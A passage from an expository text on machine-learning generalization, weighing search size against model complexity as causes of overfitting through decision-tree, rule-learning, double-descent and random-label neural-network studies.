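The argument requires a prior that describes the whole problem. Scheffer agrees that the Bayesian method is best when the prior is known, but he calls the assumption that anyone knows it "not entirely realistic". Suppose a lender considers every true error from 0% to 100% equally likely for each tree, independently of the other trees. If a tree gets 120 of the 1,000 loans wrong, the lender expects a true error of 12.1%, whether it was the only tree or the best of ten thousand. If all ten thousand in fact have a true error of about 16%, the lender will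 be far too optimistic about nearly every tree picked as the best, because the lender's prior has the trees varying enormously in quality when they are all alike.

The scores of the losing trees could have revealed this mistake. Sampling noise alone gives scores on 1,000 loans a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the ten thousand scores average 16.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, noise explains all the variation, and the winner's expected true error is about 16.4%. If they instead average 21% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, noise accounts for only a quarter of the variance, so about three quarters of the winner's nine-point lead is real, and its expected true error is about 14%. Both cases have ten thousand trees and a winning score of 12%, so a full record of the search is more useful than the count that Domingos's first method used.

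A reader who sees only the winning score can't make this check. For that reader, "12%, the best of ten thousand" and "12%, the only tree tested" are different evidence, and Domingos is right that they can justify different expectations.

A lender who doesn't trust any prior can still ask for a guarantee that holds for every D. The margin is then 0.039 for the tree copied from the manual and 0.109 for the same tree when the greedy program returns it. Even this difference comes from what each lender committed to before seeing the loans. A lender who put half the total weight on the manual's tree in advance would again get a margin of 0.043 for it, however many other trees the program scored.

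## Experiments that separate complexity from search

Larger trees often have higher error. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) reprints results for four learning systems on twelve datasets. On all twelve, the system with the largest trees had the highest error. On one dataset, trees with about 5 leaves got 1% of new cases wrong, while trees with 34 leaves got 7.4% wrong. But the systems differed in more than the size of their trees, so the comparison can't show that size caused the errors.

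In the 1990s, several researchers tried to vary either complexity or search. Many of them used the UCI repository, a collection of mostly small datasets that the University of California at Irvine distributes for testing learning programs.

### Widening the search

A covering program learns a list of if-then rules. It finds one good rule, sets aside the cases that rule covers, and looks for the next rule among the remaining cases. To build a rule, it adds conditions one at a time. A greedy version keeps only the best partial rule at each step, while a *beam search* of width b keeps the best b and tries to extend each of them. The lender's ten yes-or-no facts give 20 possible conditions, so a greedy program scores 20 + 18 + 16 = 54 rules to build one with three conditions. An exhaustive program scores all 1,160 rules with one to three conditions.

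Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that more extensive search lowered accuracy on many of the real-world problems they tried. They proposed layered search, which starts greedily and widens the search in stages until it meets a stopping criterion. Layered search was often more accurate than either greedy search or a moderately wide beam. Since it searches more than greedy search does, some extra searching evidently helped, and accuracy suffered when the search went too far.

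Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, widened the search in decision trees instead. A greedy program scores a question by how well it immediately separates the cases. A program with lookahead also takes into account the questions that could follow. Lookahead should help when two facts are useful only together, as when borrowers default if they have exactly one of two kinds of debt. Neither fact alone then separates defaulters from the rest, so a greedy program may use neither.

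Across a very large number of trees, the greedy program was as accurate as the one with lookahead, which took far more computation. Lookahead sometimes produced trees that were both larger and less accurate, which Murthy and Salzberg call pathology. Either the extra comparisons or the extra size could explain the lower accuracy in these cases, because lookahead increased both.

Other researchers kept trying to make lookahead work. In *Lookahead-based Algorithms for Anytime Induction of Decision Trees*, Esmeir and Markovitch objected that a greedy program can't use extra time even when it is available, and they offered two algorithms that use more time to build a better tree. In *Avoiding the look-ahead pathology of decision tree learning*, Last and Roizman proposed another form of lookahead designed to avoid the harm.

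### The scoring rule matters more than the width

Quinlan and Cameron-Jones used only one scoring rule and no truly exhaustive search. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) tried nine scoring rules on 22 UCI datasets, with searches ranging from a beam width of one to exhaustive. They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, in which a program trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time.

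The scoring methods differ in how highly they rate a rule that covers few cases. Suppose 80% of borrowers repay, and the lender compares two rules that predict repayment. One covers 5 past borrowers, all of whom repaid, and the other covers 100, of whom 95 repaid.

| Scoring rule | How it works | 5 of 5 | 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of covered cases that the rule gets right | 1.00 | 0.95 |
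| Laplace | adds one imaginary success and one failure | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| m-estimate | adds about 22.5 imaginary borrowers with the usual repayment rate | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Precision ranks the rule with five cases higher, and the other two scores rank the rule with a hundred higher. Rules chosen by precision became more accurate as the search widened, even though luck inflates precision more easily than the other two scores. Rules chosen by the odds ratio, another simple score, also became more accurate. Rules chosen by the more elaborate scores became less accurate, and the accuracy of those chosen by Laplace fluctuated without a steady trend.

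These effects were small. Across all beam widths, average accuracy stayed between 77% and 79% with the odds ratio and between 80% and 82% with the relative cost measure, one of the elaborate scores that lost accuracy. Programs using the relative cost measure were therefore more accurate on average than those using the odds ratio, however widely either searched.

Janssen and Fürnkranz explain the pattern by saying that a score has two uses. It estimates how well a finished rule predicts, and it guides the search by picking out partial rules worth extending. A greedy program needs both, but an exhaustive program doesn't need guidance, so a score that succeeded partly because it guided well may lose its advantage. They recommend using a separate score for each purpose.

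Tuning may also have contributed. The relative cost measure and the m-estimate each contain a constant that the researchers had set in earlier work. Janssen (2012) writes in *Heuristic Rule Learning* that this work aimed to find what makes a score perform well in a greedy covering program. Constants chosen for greedy search may work badly in exhaustive search, whether or not luck inflates the winning scores.

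Janssen also found that the main effect of exhaustive search was to find rules that were longer but more general than those found by greedy search. A longer rule can be more general because conditions differ in how many cases they exclude. "Lives in this village" is a single condition that may cover three borrowers, while "owns a home, has a job and has never missed a payment" has three conditions and may cover hundreds. If a wider search finds rules that cover more cases, their scores are less noisy. The opposite happens when a wider search adds rules with noisy scores and these win, which makes the choice worse.

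Janssen and Fürnkranz also limited the program to one rule per class plus a default prediction. Exhaustive search then improved accuracy for eight of the nine scoring rules. With precision as the scoring rule, it raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6%, while also raising complexity from an average of 6.8 conditions to 9.6. The full rule lists didn't benefit as consistently, possibly because a covering program learns its later rules from the few cases left over, where scores are noisiest.

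The study covered only small and medium-sized datasets without numerical attributes, because exhaustive search couldn't handle the rest. Rijnbeek and Kors also concluded from their own study that exhaustive search deserves consideration as an alternative to greedy search in many problems. *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules* (Webb, 1996) reports a result against exhaustive search. Webb's system learned every possible rule and used all of them, and it was less accurate than an ordinary covering program. Because the system didn't select a single rule, its lower accuracy can't have come from picking one that fit the training data by chance.

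### Every tree that fits the data

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, varied complexity without varying search. They used a parallel supercomputer to build every decision tree that classified a training set perfectly, then compared the trees' errors on other cases. Their main target rule used five yes-or-no attributes and was true when X, Y and Z all held or when A and B both held. A correct tree needs at least eight questions. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 possible cases for training and tested the trees on the other 12.

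Average error rose with tree size from seven questions to sixteen, but smaller trees were not always better. Trees with five questions had lower error than trees with four, and trees with seven had lower error than trees with six. Among the very largest trees, error also fell slightly with size.

The number of entirely correct trees helps explain the middle of this range:

| Questions in the tree | Trees that fit the 20 training cases | Trees that are also right on the other 12 | Share |
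|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 117 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 377 | 17.8 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,800 | 50.2 | 2.8% |
| 13 | 5,069 | 66.6 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1,911 | 14.8 | 0.8% |

There are more correct trees with thirteen questions than with eight, but the number of wrong trees that happen to fit grows much faster. A program that picks a fitting tree at random therefore does better with eight questions than with thirteen.

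This result is hard to explain by search if search means the number of trees scored. Every tree had zero training error, so its gap between training error and error on new cases was equal to its error on new cases. The trees all came from the same enumeration, so the amount of search was the same, yet size was related to the gap. A defender of the search explanation could answer that there are more large trees in total, so some wrong large tree is more likely to fit the training data. That is Pearl's counting argument, which concerns the size of a class, not the number of trees a program scored.

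The result also counts against the disputed razor, but it depends on the choice of target. A tree needs at least eight questions to get all 32 cases right, so the smallest trees had to make mistakes. In one version, Murphy and Pazzani trained on 31 cases and tested on the last one. Any tree with fewer than eight questions that fits the 31 must get the last one wrong, so that version could not have favoured the smallest trees. When they used simpler targets, such as "A" or "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate, though error still didn't rise steadily with size.

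They also checked whether unrepresentative samples had caused the small trees' errors. Five questions still had an advantage over four after they removed the 31 most unbalanced of the 100 training sets. The advantage also remained when they drew training and test cases from the same distribution with repeats allowed, as learning theory usually assumes, although errors were lower because many test cases had already appeared in training.

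In a further 1,000 trials, Murphy and Pazzani compared trees in pairs. The smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. But when the smallest fitting tree had six questions, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time. In 599 of the 1,000 trials, the size most likely to be most accurate was larger than the smallest available. Murphy and Pazzani found these sizes by looking at the test results, so a program couldn't have used them without access to the target.

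They still recommend preferring simpler trees when nothing is known about the target. They argue that so many complicated trees fit the data that choosing one without further knowledge is unlikely to succeed. Their training labels contained no errors, so the experiments did not test trees that fit mislabelled cases.

### Adding branches without changing the fit

In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Webb (1996) used a program called C4.5X to add branches to finished decision trees built by the greedy program C4.5. The new branches affect only regions with no training cases, so the larger tree gives the same answer as the original for every training case.

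Suppose a tree predicts repayment for everyone with a debt below 5,000, because the three past borrowers with such small debts all repaid. Suppose also that five past borrowers had missed many payments, and that all five had larger debts and defaulted. For a new applicant with a small debt and many missed payments, C4.5 predicts repayment because its tree tests only debt. Webb's C4.5X instead compares the evidence from both groups using the Laplace score, which is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80 for the three who repaid and (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.86 for the five who defaulted. Because the second score is higher, C4.5X adds a test for missed payments and predicts default.

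Webb tested this on thirteen UCI datasets, randomly splitting each 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. He enlarged both the unpruned and pruned trees that C4.5 produced, increasing the number of nodes (questions and leaves) by about half in most cases. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of the 26 comparisons and fell significantly in two. The average gain was about 0.7 percentage points for unpruned trees and 0.4 for pruned ones.

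Since training error stayed the same while true error usually fell, the gap between them usually narrowed. One would expect it to widen, both because the tree grew and because C4.5X makes many comparisons, trying every numerical attribute and many thresholds at every leaf. But those comparisons couldn't inflate the training score, because no new branch changed the prediction for any training case.

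On a dataset about diabetes among the Pima, a Native American people, two versions ended up almost the same size:

| Tree | Average nodes | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5, unpruned | 165 | 70.2% |
| The same, with added branches | 239 | 71.3% |
| C4.5, pruned | 112 | 72.2% |
| The same, with added branches | 164 | 72.8% |

The unpruned tree and the pruned tree with added branches both have about 164 nodes, but the second is 2.6 points more accurate. Removing branches improved accuracy, and so did adding different ones. Webb says his results don't support complexity for its own sake and don't count against pruning.

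Webb's significance tests overstate the evidence, because the 100 random splits of each dataset reuse the same cases and so their results aren't independent. A standard correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio would divide the test statistics by about five, and none of the 26 differences would then be significant by itself. The direction of the differences is more convincing. For unpruned trees, accuracy rose on twelve of the thirteen datasets. Three of the thirteen contain the same thyroid patients, but accuracy rose on all ten of the others, which would happen about once in a thousand times if rises and falls were equally likely.

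According to an abstract on Webb's page *occams razor in machine learning*, the original method worked mainly by reducing variance, which is how much a program's predictions change from one training sample to another. A newer method kept the improvement in accuracy while adding far less complexity to the tree, so most of the extra nodes in the original experiment were unnecessary for the gain.

### Disputes over what counts as small

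Counting nodes is a crude way to measure complexity, because a longer set of rules can make the same predictions as a shorter one. Webb gives the example of splitting a rule for ages 20 to 40 into one for ages 20 to 30 and another for ages 30 to 40. The branches he adds do change predictions, so they don't just make the tree longer, but a defender of simplicity can still ask for a better measure.

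Needham and Dowe replied along these lines in 2001, in *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*. They argued that the experiments against the razor had tested node counts, and that the razor does better if simplicity means a short message. The message consists of the tree followed by the training labels, written as briefly as the tree allows. Two trees with the same number of nodes can then have different lengths. In the lender's tree, for instance, naming the first question takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but naming one at the third level takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits because fewer questions remain.

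Webb had already considered message length. He pointed out that under the usual codes, evidence from neighbouring regions alone would never justify a branch, yet such branches had improved his trees. A different code could give the enlarged trees short descriptions, but the test is fair only if the researcher fixes the code in advance, as the Occam bound also requires.

Esmeir and Markovitch offered a different defense of small trees in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007). They thought earlier experiments had covered too few problems. Most real datasets have far too many fitting trees to list, so they sampled them. Smaller trees tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was statistically significant in most domains they examined.

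This contradicts Murphy and Pazzani less than it seems to. In their main experiment, most of the trees that fit the data had between nine and sixteen questions, and in that range error rose with size. In a random sample, smaller trees would therefore usually be better, even though trees with seven questions beat trees with six. Preferring smaller trees can be a good rule of thumb even if the smallest tree isn't the best choice.

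### Do one-attribute rules show that simplicity works?

Holte's main experiment is often taken as support for simplicity. His program, 1R, builds one rule for each attribute and returns the rule with the lowest training error. Each rule predicts the most common class for each value of its attribute. Holte compared 1R with a 1990 version of C4.5 on 16 datasets, using 25 random splits with two thirds of the cases for training and the rest for testing.

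On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5. Two datasets accounted for much of this gap, including one on which 1R scored 67.6% and C4.5 scored 99.2%. On the other fourteen, the average gap was 3.1 points.

1R's success could be due to its simple rules or to its small search, since it compares only one rule per attribute (between 4 and 36 here). But C4.5 had the higher average accuracy on all sixteen datasets, so neither its larger trees nor its wider search made it less accurate overall than 1R. Holte also forced C4.5 to build one-attribute rules, and they were never more accurate than its usual pruned trees. His results show that extra complexity often brought little benefit on these datasets, but not that it caused overfitting.

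A rule that uses only one attribute can overfit badly when that attribute has many possible values, even if the program considers no other attribute. To guard against this, Holte deleted attributes like patients' names from two datasets, because a one-attribute rule based on names is a lookup table. For numerical attributes, he usually required each interval except the last to contain more than six cases of the same class.

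Holte also calculated how accurate 1R would be if it always chose the candidate that did best on the *test* cases. This raised its average accuracy by 3.6 points and nearly closed the gap with C4.5 on most datasets. He called the figure a rather optimistic upper bound, and much of the increase probably came from candidates that did well by luck on small test sets. The largest increase, 15.9 points, came from a dataset with 57 cases, which leaves only 19 for each test. On the four datasets with more than 3,000 cases, the increase was at most 1.6 points.

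### Varying model size and the number of tests

In *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, Zahálka and Zelezný (2011) directly tested Domingos's claim that the risk of overfitting depends only on how many models a program tests, not on the complexity of the one it selects. They used polynomial classifiers on 30 UCI datasets, and the results favoured Domingos's claim at the 5% significance level.

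A polynomial classifier adds up weighted attributes and weighted products of attributes, then predicts a class from the total. Such models suit the question because their complexity and the number of hypotheses tested seem to be separate settings. With ten attributes, a full polynomial has 11 weights with no products, 66 with products of up to two attributes and 286 with products of up to three. With any of these forms, a program can score ten sets of weights or ten thousand.

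Yet Zahálka and Zelezný warn that their own experiments show how problematic it is to decouple the two factors. The lender's trees, with predictions either filled in beforehand or set by majority vote, show how large the difficulty can be. Suppose defaults are coin tosses, so that every tree has a true error of 50%, and the lender has 1,000 loans. If the listed trees' scores are independent and the loans are spread evenly over the leaves, the expected results are:

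| What the program does | Trees scored | Training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from a list of 2-leaf trees, predictions filled in | 60 | 46.3% | 3.7 points |
| Picks from a list of 200-leaf trees, predictions filled in | 60 | 46.3% | 3.7 points |
| Fills in one 2-leaf tree by majority vote | 1 | 48.2% | 1.8 points |
| Fills in one 200-leaf tree by majority vote | 1 | 31.3% | 18.8 points |

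Tree size has no effect on the gap for ready-made trees but a large effect for fitted ones. A program choosing among ready-made trees would need more than 10^32 independent ones to get a gap of 18.8 points. An experiment's result can therefore depend on whether the experimenter counts fitting a model as one test or very many.

A small class also limits how much a program can search. Ten yes-or-no facts allow only 22 different rules that use at most one fact, counting the two that make the same prediction for everyone. A program that tests sixty such rules must therefore test some more than once. The same number of tests can be a smaller search in a simple class than in a complex one, where further tests keep adding new alternatives.

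The significance level doesn't show that *only* the number of tests affects overfitting, which is the stronger part of the hypothesis, either. Complexity could also have an effect. To test this stronger claim, an experiment would have to bound the effect of complexity tightly, both for models whose weights the program fits and for models it only picks.

### From a change in accuracy to a cause

Widening a beam inflates the winning score, but it may also find rules that are truly better, and it changes how many cases the winning rules cover. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones observed the net effect of these three changes on their problems, and Janssen and Fürnkranz observed a different net effect when they changed the scoring rule. Neither result isolates the inflation. An experiment to isolate it would record the winning rule's training score and its accuracy on new cases at each width, and measure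 how the difference grew.

Another approach keeps the program's candidates the same and changes only how it scores them. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* argues that the m-estimate, the usual protection against rules that cover few cases, only partly removes the optimism that comes from comparing many rules. The paper also adjusts the scores for the number of comparisons. Jensen's adjusted pruning test uses the same principle. If such a correction improves results, that is more direct evidence about search than the effect of changing the beam width, though the corrected program may also return smaller models, as Domingos's did.

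The question has come up again with language models, which can use beam search to keep several partial answers and extend those that score best. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how noise in the scores creates a bias that grows with the number of candidates, so that widening the beam can make the final answer worse. The model stays fixed while the search changes, which avoids one of the difficulties in the tree experiments.

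Whether small or large hypotheses do better also depends on what there is to learn. Webb reports that Murphy's 1995 follow-up to the work on fitting trees found that preferring small trees worked well when a simple tree described the target best, and preferring large trees worked well when the target needed a complex one. Cullen Schaffer had proved in 1994 that no such preference beats any other on average over all possible learning tasks. Webb answers that people don't choose tasks at random. They record attributes they expect to matter and use programs that can express the relationships they expect to find. Average results over thirteen or thirty UCI datasets therefore partly reflect the kinds of problem people chose to put in the repository.

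## Neural networks with more parameters than data

Unlike the small trees and rule lists in those experiments, neural networks are usually large. They pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums and often have far more adjustable weights than there are training cases. Based on parameter count alone, we would expect them to overfit severely.

If we measure search by counting the networks a training program tries, we should expect hardly any overfitting. Programs usually train networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which starts from random weights, takes a small batch of training cases, works out which small change to the weights would reduce the error on that batch fastest, makes that change and repeats with another batch. The program follows one path and never picks from a list of finished networks. Different data would have led it down a different path, though, so it could have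 reached far more networks than it visits.

### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. These are the results without any complexity penalty or other protection against overfitting:

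| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

With the true labels, all three networks also fitted the training data perfectly. Inception's gap was therefore 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Both runs used the same network and training procedure, and random labels increased the training time by only a small factor.

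If an upper bound on the gap between training and test accuracy depends only on the network and the training procedure, it must also hold for random labels, so it can't be below 90 points. The number of weights, the number of networks that training visits and the number it could reach therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

This experiment is strong evidence that gradient descent can reach more than a small, simple part of the class. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the photographs, and if the program could fit only a tiny share of them, it would almost certainly have failed on a random labeling. For 10^50,000 rules and 50,000 cases, the finite-class formula gives a margin of 1.07, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

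Complexity penalties did not explain the small gap either. Inception reached 89.1% test accuracy when trained with a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped copies of the photographs, only about three points more than without them. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share they randomized. The networks evidently learned the pattern that remained while memorizing the random labels.

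When labels are noisy, the gap between training error and true error can't shrink to zero for a network that fits its training data perfectly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that if even the best possible classifier has a true error of q, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data it was trained on. A guarantee that the gap shrinks towards zero therefore can't apply to such a network, even if its predictions are nearly as good as possible.

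### Test error that falls twice

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that as a model gains parameters, its test error often rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern they named *double descent*. The peak comes where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training case. With more parameters than that, test error typically drops below the lowest error of smaller models. More parameters therefore don't always cause more overfitting. If they did, test error would keep rising once a model was large enough to fit noise.

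In one experiment, a two-layer network kept its first layer at random values and fitted only the second. Trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, it was useless on new digits when it had 10,000 random features and most accurate when it had far more. An ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits had its highest error on new digits at about 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), or one weight for each combination of a training image and a possible digit.

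Linear regression has the same peak, and there we can calculate it. Once there are more predictors than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Suppose the program then picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, the *minimum-norm* solution. Suppose also that the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1 and the predictors are independent standard normal variables. With n cases and p predictors, the earlier formula for the expected error on new cases, 1 + p/(n − p − 1), holds if p is below n − 1. If p is above n + 1, the expected error is

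1 + n/(p − n − 1)

For n = 100, this gives:

| Predictors | Training error | Error on new cases | Effective parameters on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 102 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.1 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.01 | 1 |

With about 100 predictors, the program can fit the noise in almost only one way, often with huge coefficients that produce very inaccurate predictions for new cases. With 10,000, it can spread the noise over thousands of small coefficients, whose effects on a new case mostly cancel out. The program computes a single fit in every row, so the number of hypotheses visited doesn't explain the peak any better than the number of coefficients does.

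The example doesn't show that large models are good, because using no predictors would give an error of 1.00, lower than in any row. *Double descent* also doesn't guarantee that size helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, attributes the second fall in error to large size combined with a harmless way of choosing among the perfect fits. Belkin and colleagues think that the right choice on their data was the smoothest function, and that larger classes contain smoother perfect fits. When they fitted ten points, the scaled norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

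Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern networks, both as the networks grew and as training continued. They proposed measuring a training procedure's *effective model complexity*, the largest number of cases it can fit almost perfectly. They conjectured that the peak comes where this number is close to the number of training cases. More data can then make predictions worse by moving a model into the peak. In the regression example with 110 predictors, the error rises from 1.85 with 50 cases to 12.1 with 100, then falls to 2.24 with 200. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, the pattern appears when networks are trained without early stopping or a complexity penalty.

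### A different count on the horizontal axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argued that outside deep learning the second fall in error comes from changing what "more parameters" means partway along the graph. In one of Belkin's experiments, the model first grew by adding leaves to a single tree. When the tree could gain no more leaves, the model grew by averaging more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Error fell and sometimes rose again as leaves increased, but it only fell as trees increased. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

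In regression, a minimum-norm fit with more predictors than cases is provably equivalent to an ordinary fit of n coefficients, where n is the number of cases. The method combines the predictors into n new ones without using the outcomes, then fits one coefficient to each. Adding predictors beyond n improves the combinations without adding coefficients to fit.

They also adapted effective degrees of freedom to new inputs. Each prediction in these methods is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Their measure sums the squares of those weights, averages the result over new inputs and multiplies by n. The last column of the regression table shows it rising to over 1,000 and then falling to 1. When they plotted test error against this measure instead of the number of parameters, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

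This rescues the complexity explanation only in a weak sense. The measure is the rescaled variance of the predictions, and in the pure-noise example the error is exactly 1 plus one hundredth of the measure, so the two had to agree. On real data, error also depends on what the model misses, so the U-shaped curve was not guaranteed. It shows that models with less noise in their predictions overfit less, but not why a larger model should have less noise. Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out of their study.

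### Guessing until a network fits

The amount of search is easy to count in a crude learning program called *guess-and-check*. It draws all of a network's weights at random and tests whether the network classifies every training case correctly. If the network fails, the program discards it and draws another.

Suppose the program makes at most N draws. As in the proof of the 1987 Occam theorem, a network with true error above e fits all n training cases with probability below (1 − e)^n. The program doesn't use the data to choose its guesses, so the union bound applies to the N networks:

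Pr(the program returns a network with true error above e) ≤ N(1 − e)^n

With a million draws, 1,000 cases and e = 0.02, the probability is at most 0.0017. If the lender accepts a risk δ of being misled, the limit on the true error is roughly

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses selected from, so allowing a thousand times as many guesses raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 cases. It doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a network with ten weights as for one with ten billion.

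The formula also gives different limits for real and random labels. If the labels are coin tosses, any given network has a 2^(−1000) chance of fitting 1,000 of them, so the program needs about 10^301 guesses and the limit on the true error is no better than chance. If some pattern in the data lets a random network fit after a million guesses, the limit is under 2%.

Making more guesses does not in itself make the result worse. Guess-and-check returns a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data, as Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. For a given network design and training set, a network found on the third guess is therefore no better, on average, than one found on the three-millionth. A high count matters because it suggests that few random networks fit, so the data had to rule out nearly all of them.

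### Does the architecture or the optimizer prevent overfitting?

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to gradient descent when there were few training examples. According to the group's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the networks had more than 10,000 weights and used between 2 and 32 examples to learn to distinguish two kinds of image. Some settings of the weights classify every training image correctly but get all 10,000 test images wrong. Random guessing seldom found such settings, although nothing in the procedure steers away from them.

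Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well occupy a far larger volume of weight space than those that generalize badly. If they are right, the network's architecture would prevent most overfitting, whichever method finds the weights.

However, Chiang's group had compared only networks with similar training *loss*, which also depends on how confidently a network gives its answers. Their slides acknowledge that gradient descent does much better without this restriction. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the group had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, which made it almost stop improving once it fitted the training data. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent from those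 weights and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard starting point, gradient descent reached 96.3%. It also improved almost every network that guess-and-check had found, even though those networks made no errors on the training data.

Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks:

| Change | Guesses needed to fit the data | Test accuracy of guess-and-check | Test accuracy of gradient descent |
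|---|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | about the same | about the same | higher |
| More layers | more | lower | lower or unchanged |

The guess-and-check results are good evidence that the number of weights doesn't cause overfitting. Widening the networks added weights but barely changed the number of guesses needed or the accuracy. Adding layers made fits rarer and less accurate, as expected if the gap between training and test accuracy depends on how many networks must be tried to find one that fits the data. Peleg and Hein describe the deeper networks as producing more complex functions, so someone who attributes overfitting to complexity can accept this result too, provided complexity means something other than size.

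These experiments were too small to test the guarantee. With 16 cases and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the true error is 17% for a single guess and 38% for a hundred. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of cases, so nobody can run guess-and-check on tens of thousands of photographs. Peleg and Hein also warn that the harm from extra layers may occur only with small training sets.

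Alexander and colleagues studied the question in a simpler problem that they could solve mathematically. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, knowing that the table has *low rank*, which means a few underlying patterns generate all its rows. The program represents the table as a product of several matrices, a common stand-in for the layers of a network. They proved that as the matrices get wider, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than ignoring the measurements. As the number of matrices grows, guess-and-check improves until it is perfect, at least when there are no nonlinear steps between them. Gradient descent did well in all their experiments.

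Extra depth helped here but hurt in Peleg and Hein's image experiments. A product of many random matrices tends to have nearly rank one, so a deep random factorization favors the kind of table sought here. A very wide factorization behaves like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured entries give no information about the others. Whether random weights generalize therefore depends on how well the solutions the architecture favors suit the problem, and in some cases only the optimizer favors useful ones.

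### Why random networks favour simple functions

Networks trained by guess-and-check can generalize because random weights produce some functions far more often than others. If every function were equally likely, fitting the training set this way would provide no information about other cases. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, trace the unequal frequencies to the many ways a large network can contain a small one.

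A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has about 10 million weights. Suppose a network with 10 units per layer could perform the task. The large network can compute the same function if the weights leading into ten units in each layer are fixed and the output ignores all the other units. That fixes about 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000 weights and leaves the other 9.9 million free to take any value. If each weight has k possible values, at least about one in k^100,000 large networks computes the small network's function. The logarithm of the number of random guesses needed to find one is then at most about 100,000 · ln k, instead of the 10 million · ln k it would be if every weight had to be fixed.

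The number of training cases needed then also falls by a factor of about 100, by the guess-and-check guarantee. Madhow and Wang credit this counting argument to a 2024 paper by Buzaglo and colleagues, which assumed that weights take a limited set of values. They extended it to weights that can take any value within a range, which introduces an extra factor that can be as large as the depth of the small network. Their theorem covers networks of *ReLU* units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. It is consistent with Alexander's result on width, which concerns other kinds of unit, and its limit on the error also gets looser as the network widens.

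The theorem supports the idea that a large class can generalize without help from the optimizer. But its limit on the error rate still requires well over 100,000 cases in this example, and wrong labels weaken it quickly. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the limit is roughly that share multiplied by the width of the network. With 1,000 units per layer, the limit is useless once about one label in a thousand is wrong, although Zhang's networks kept learning with far more noise.

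According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a model that fits its training data perfectly needs a flexible class of functions, a training procedure that requires a close fit, and a preference for the simpler of the functions that fit in order to generalize well. Wilson describes this as a preference for low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that neural networks have such a preference built in. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced Zhang's random-label results with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that can also fit almost anything but strongly favours smooth functions. So neural networks aren't the only models that can memorize random labels and still generalize from real ones.

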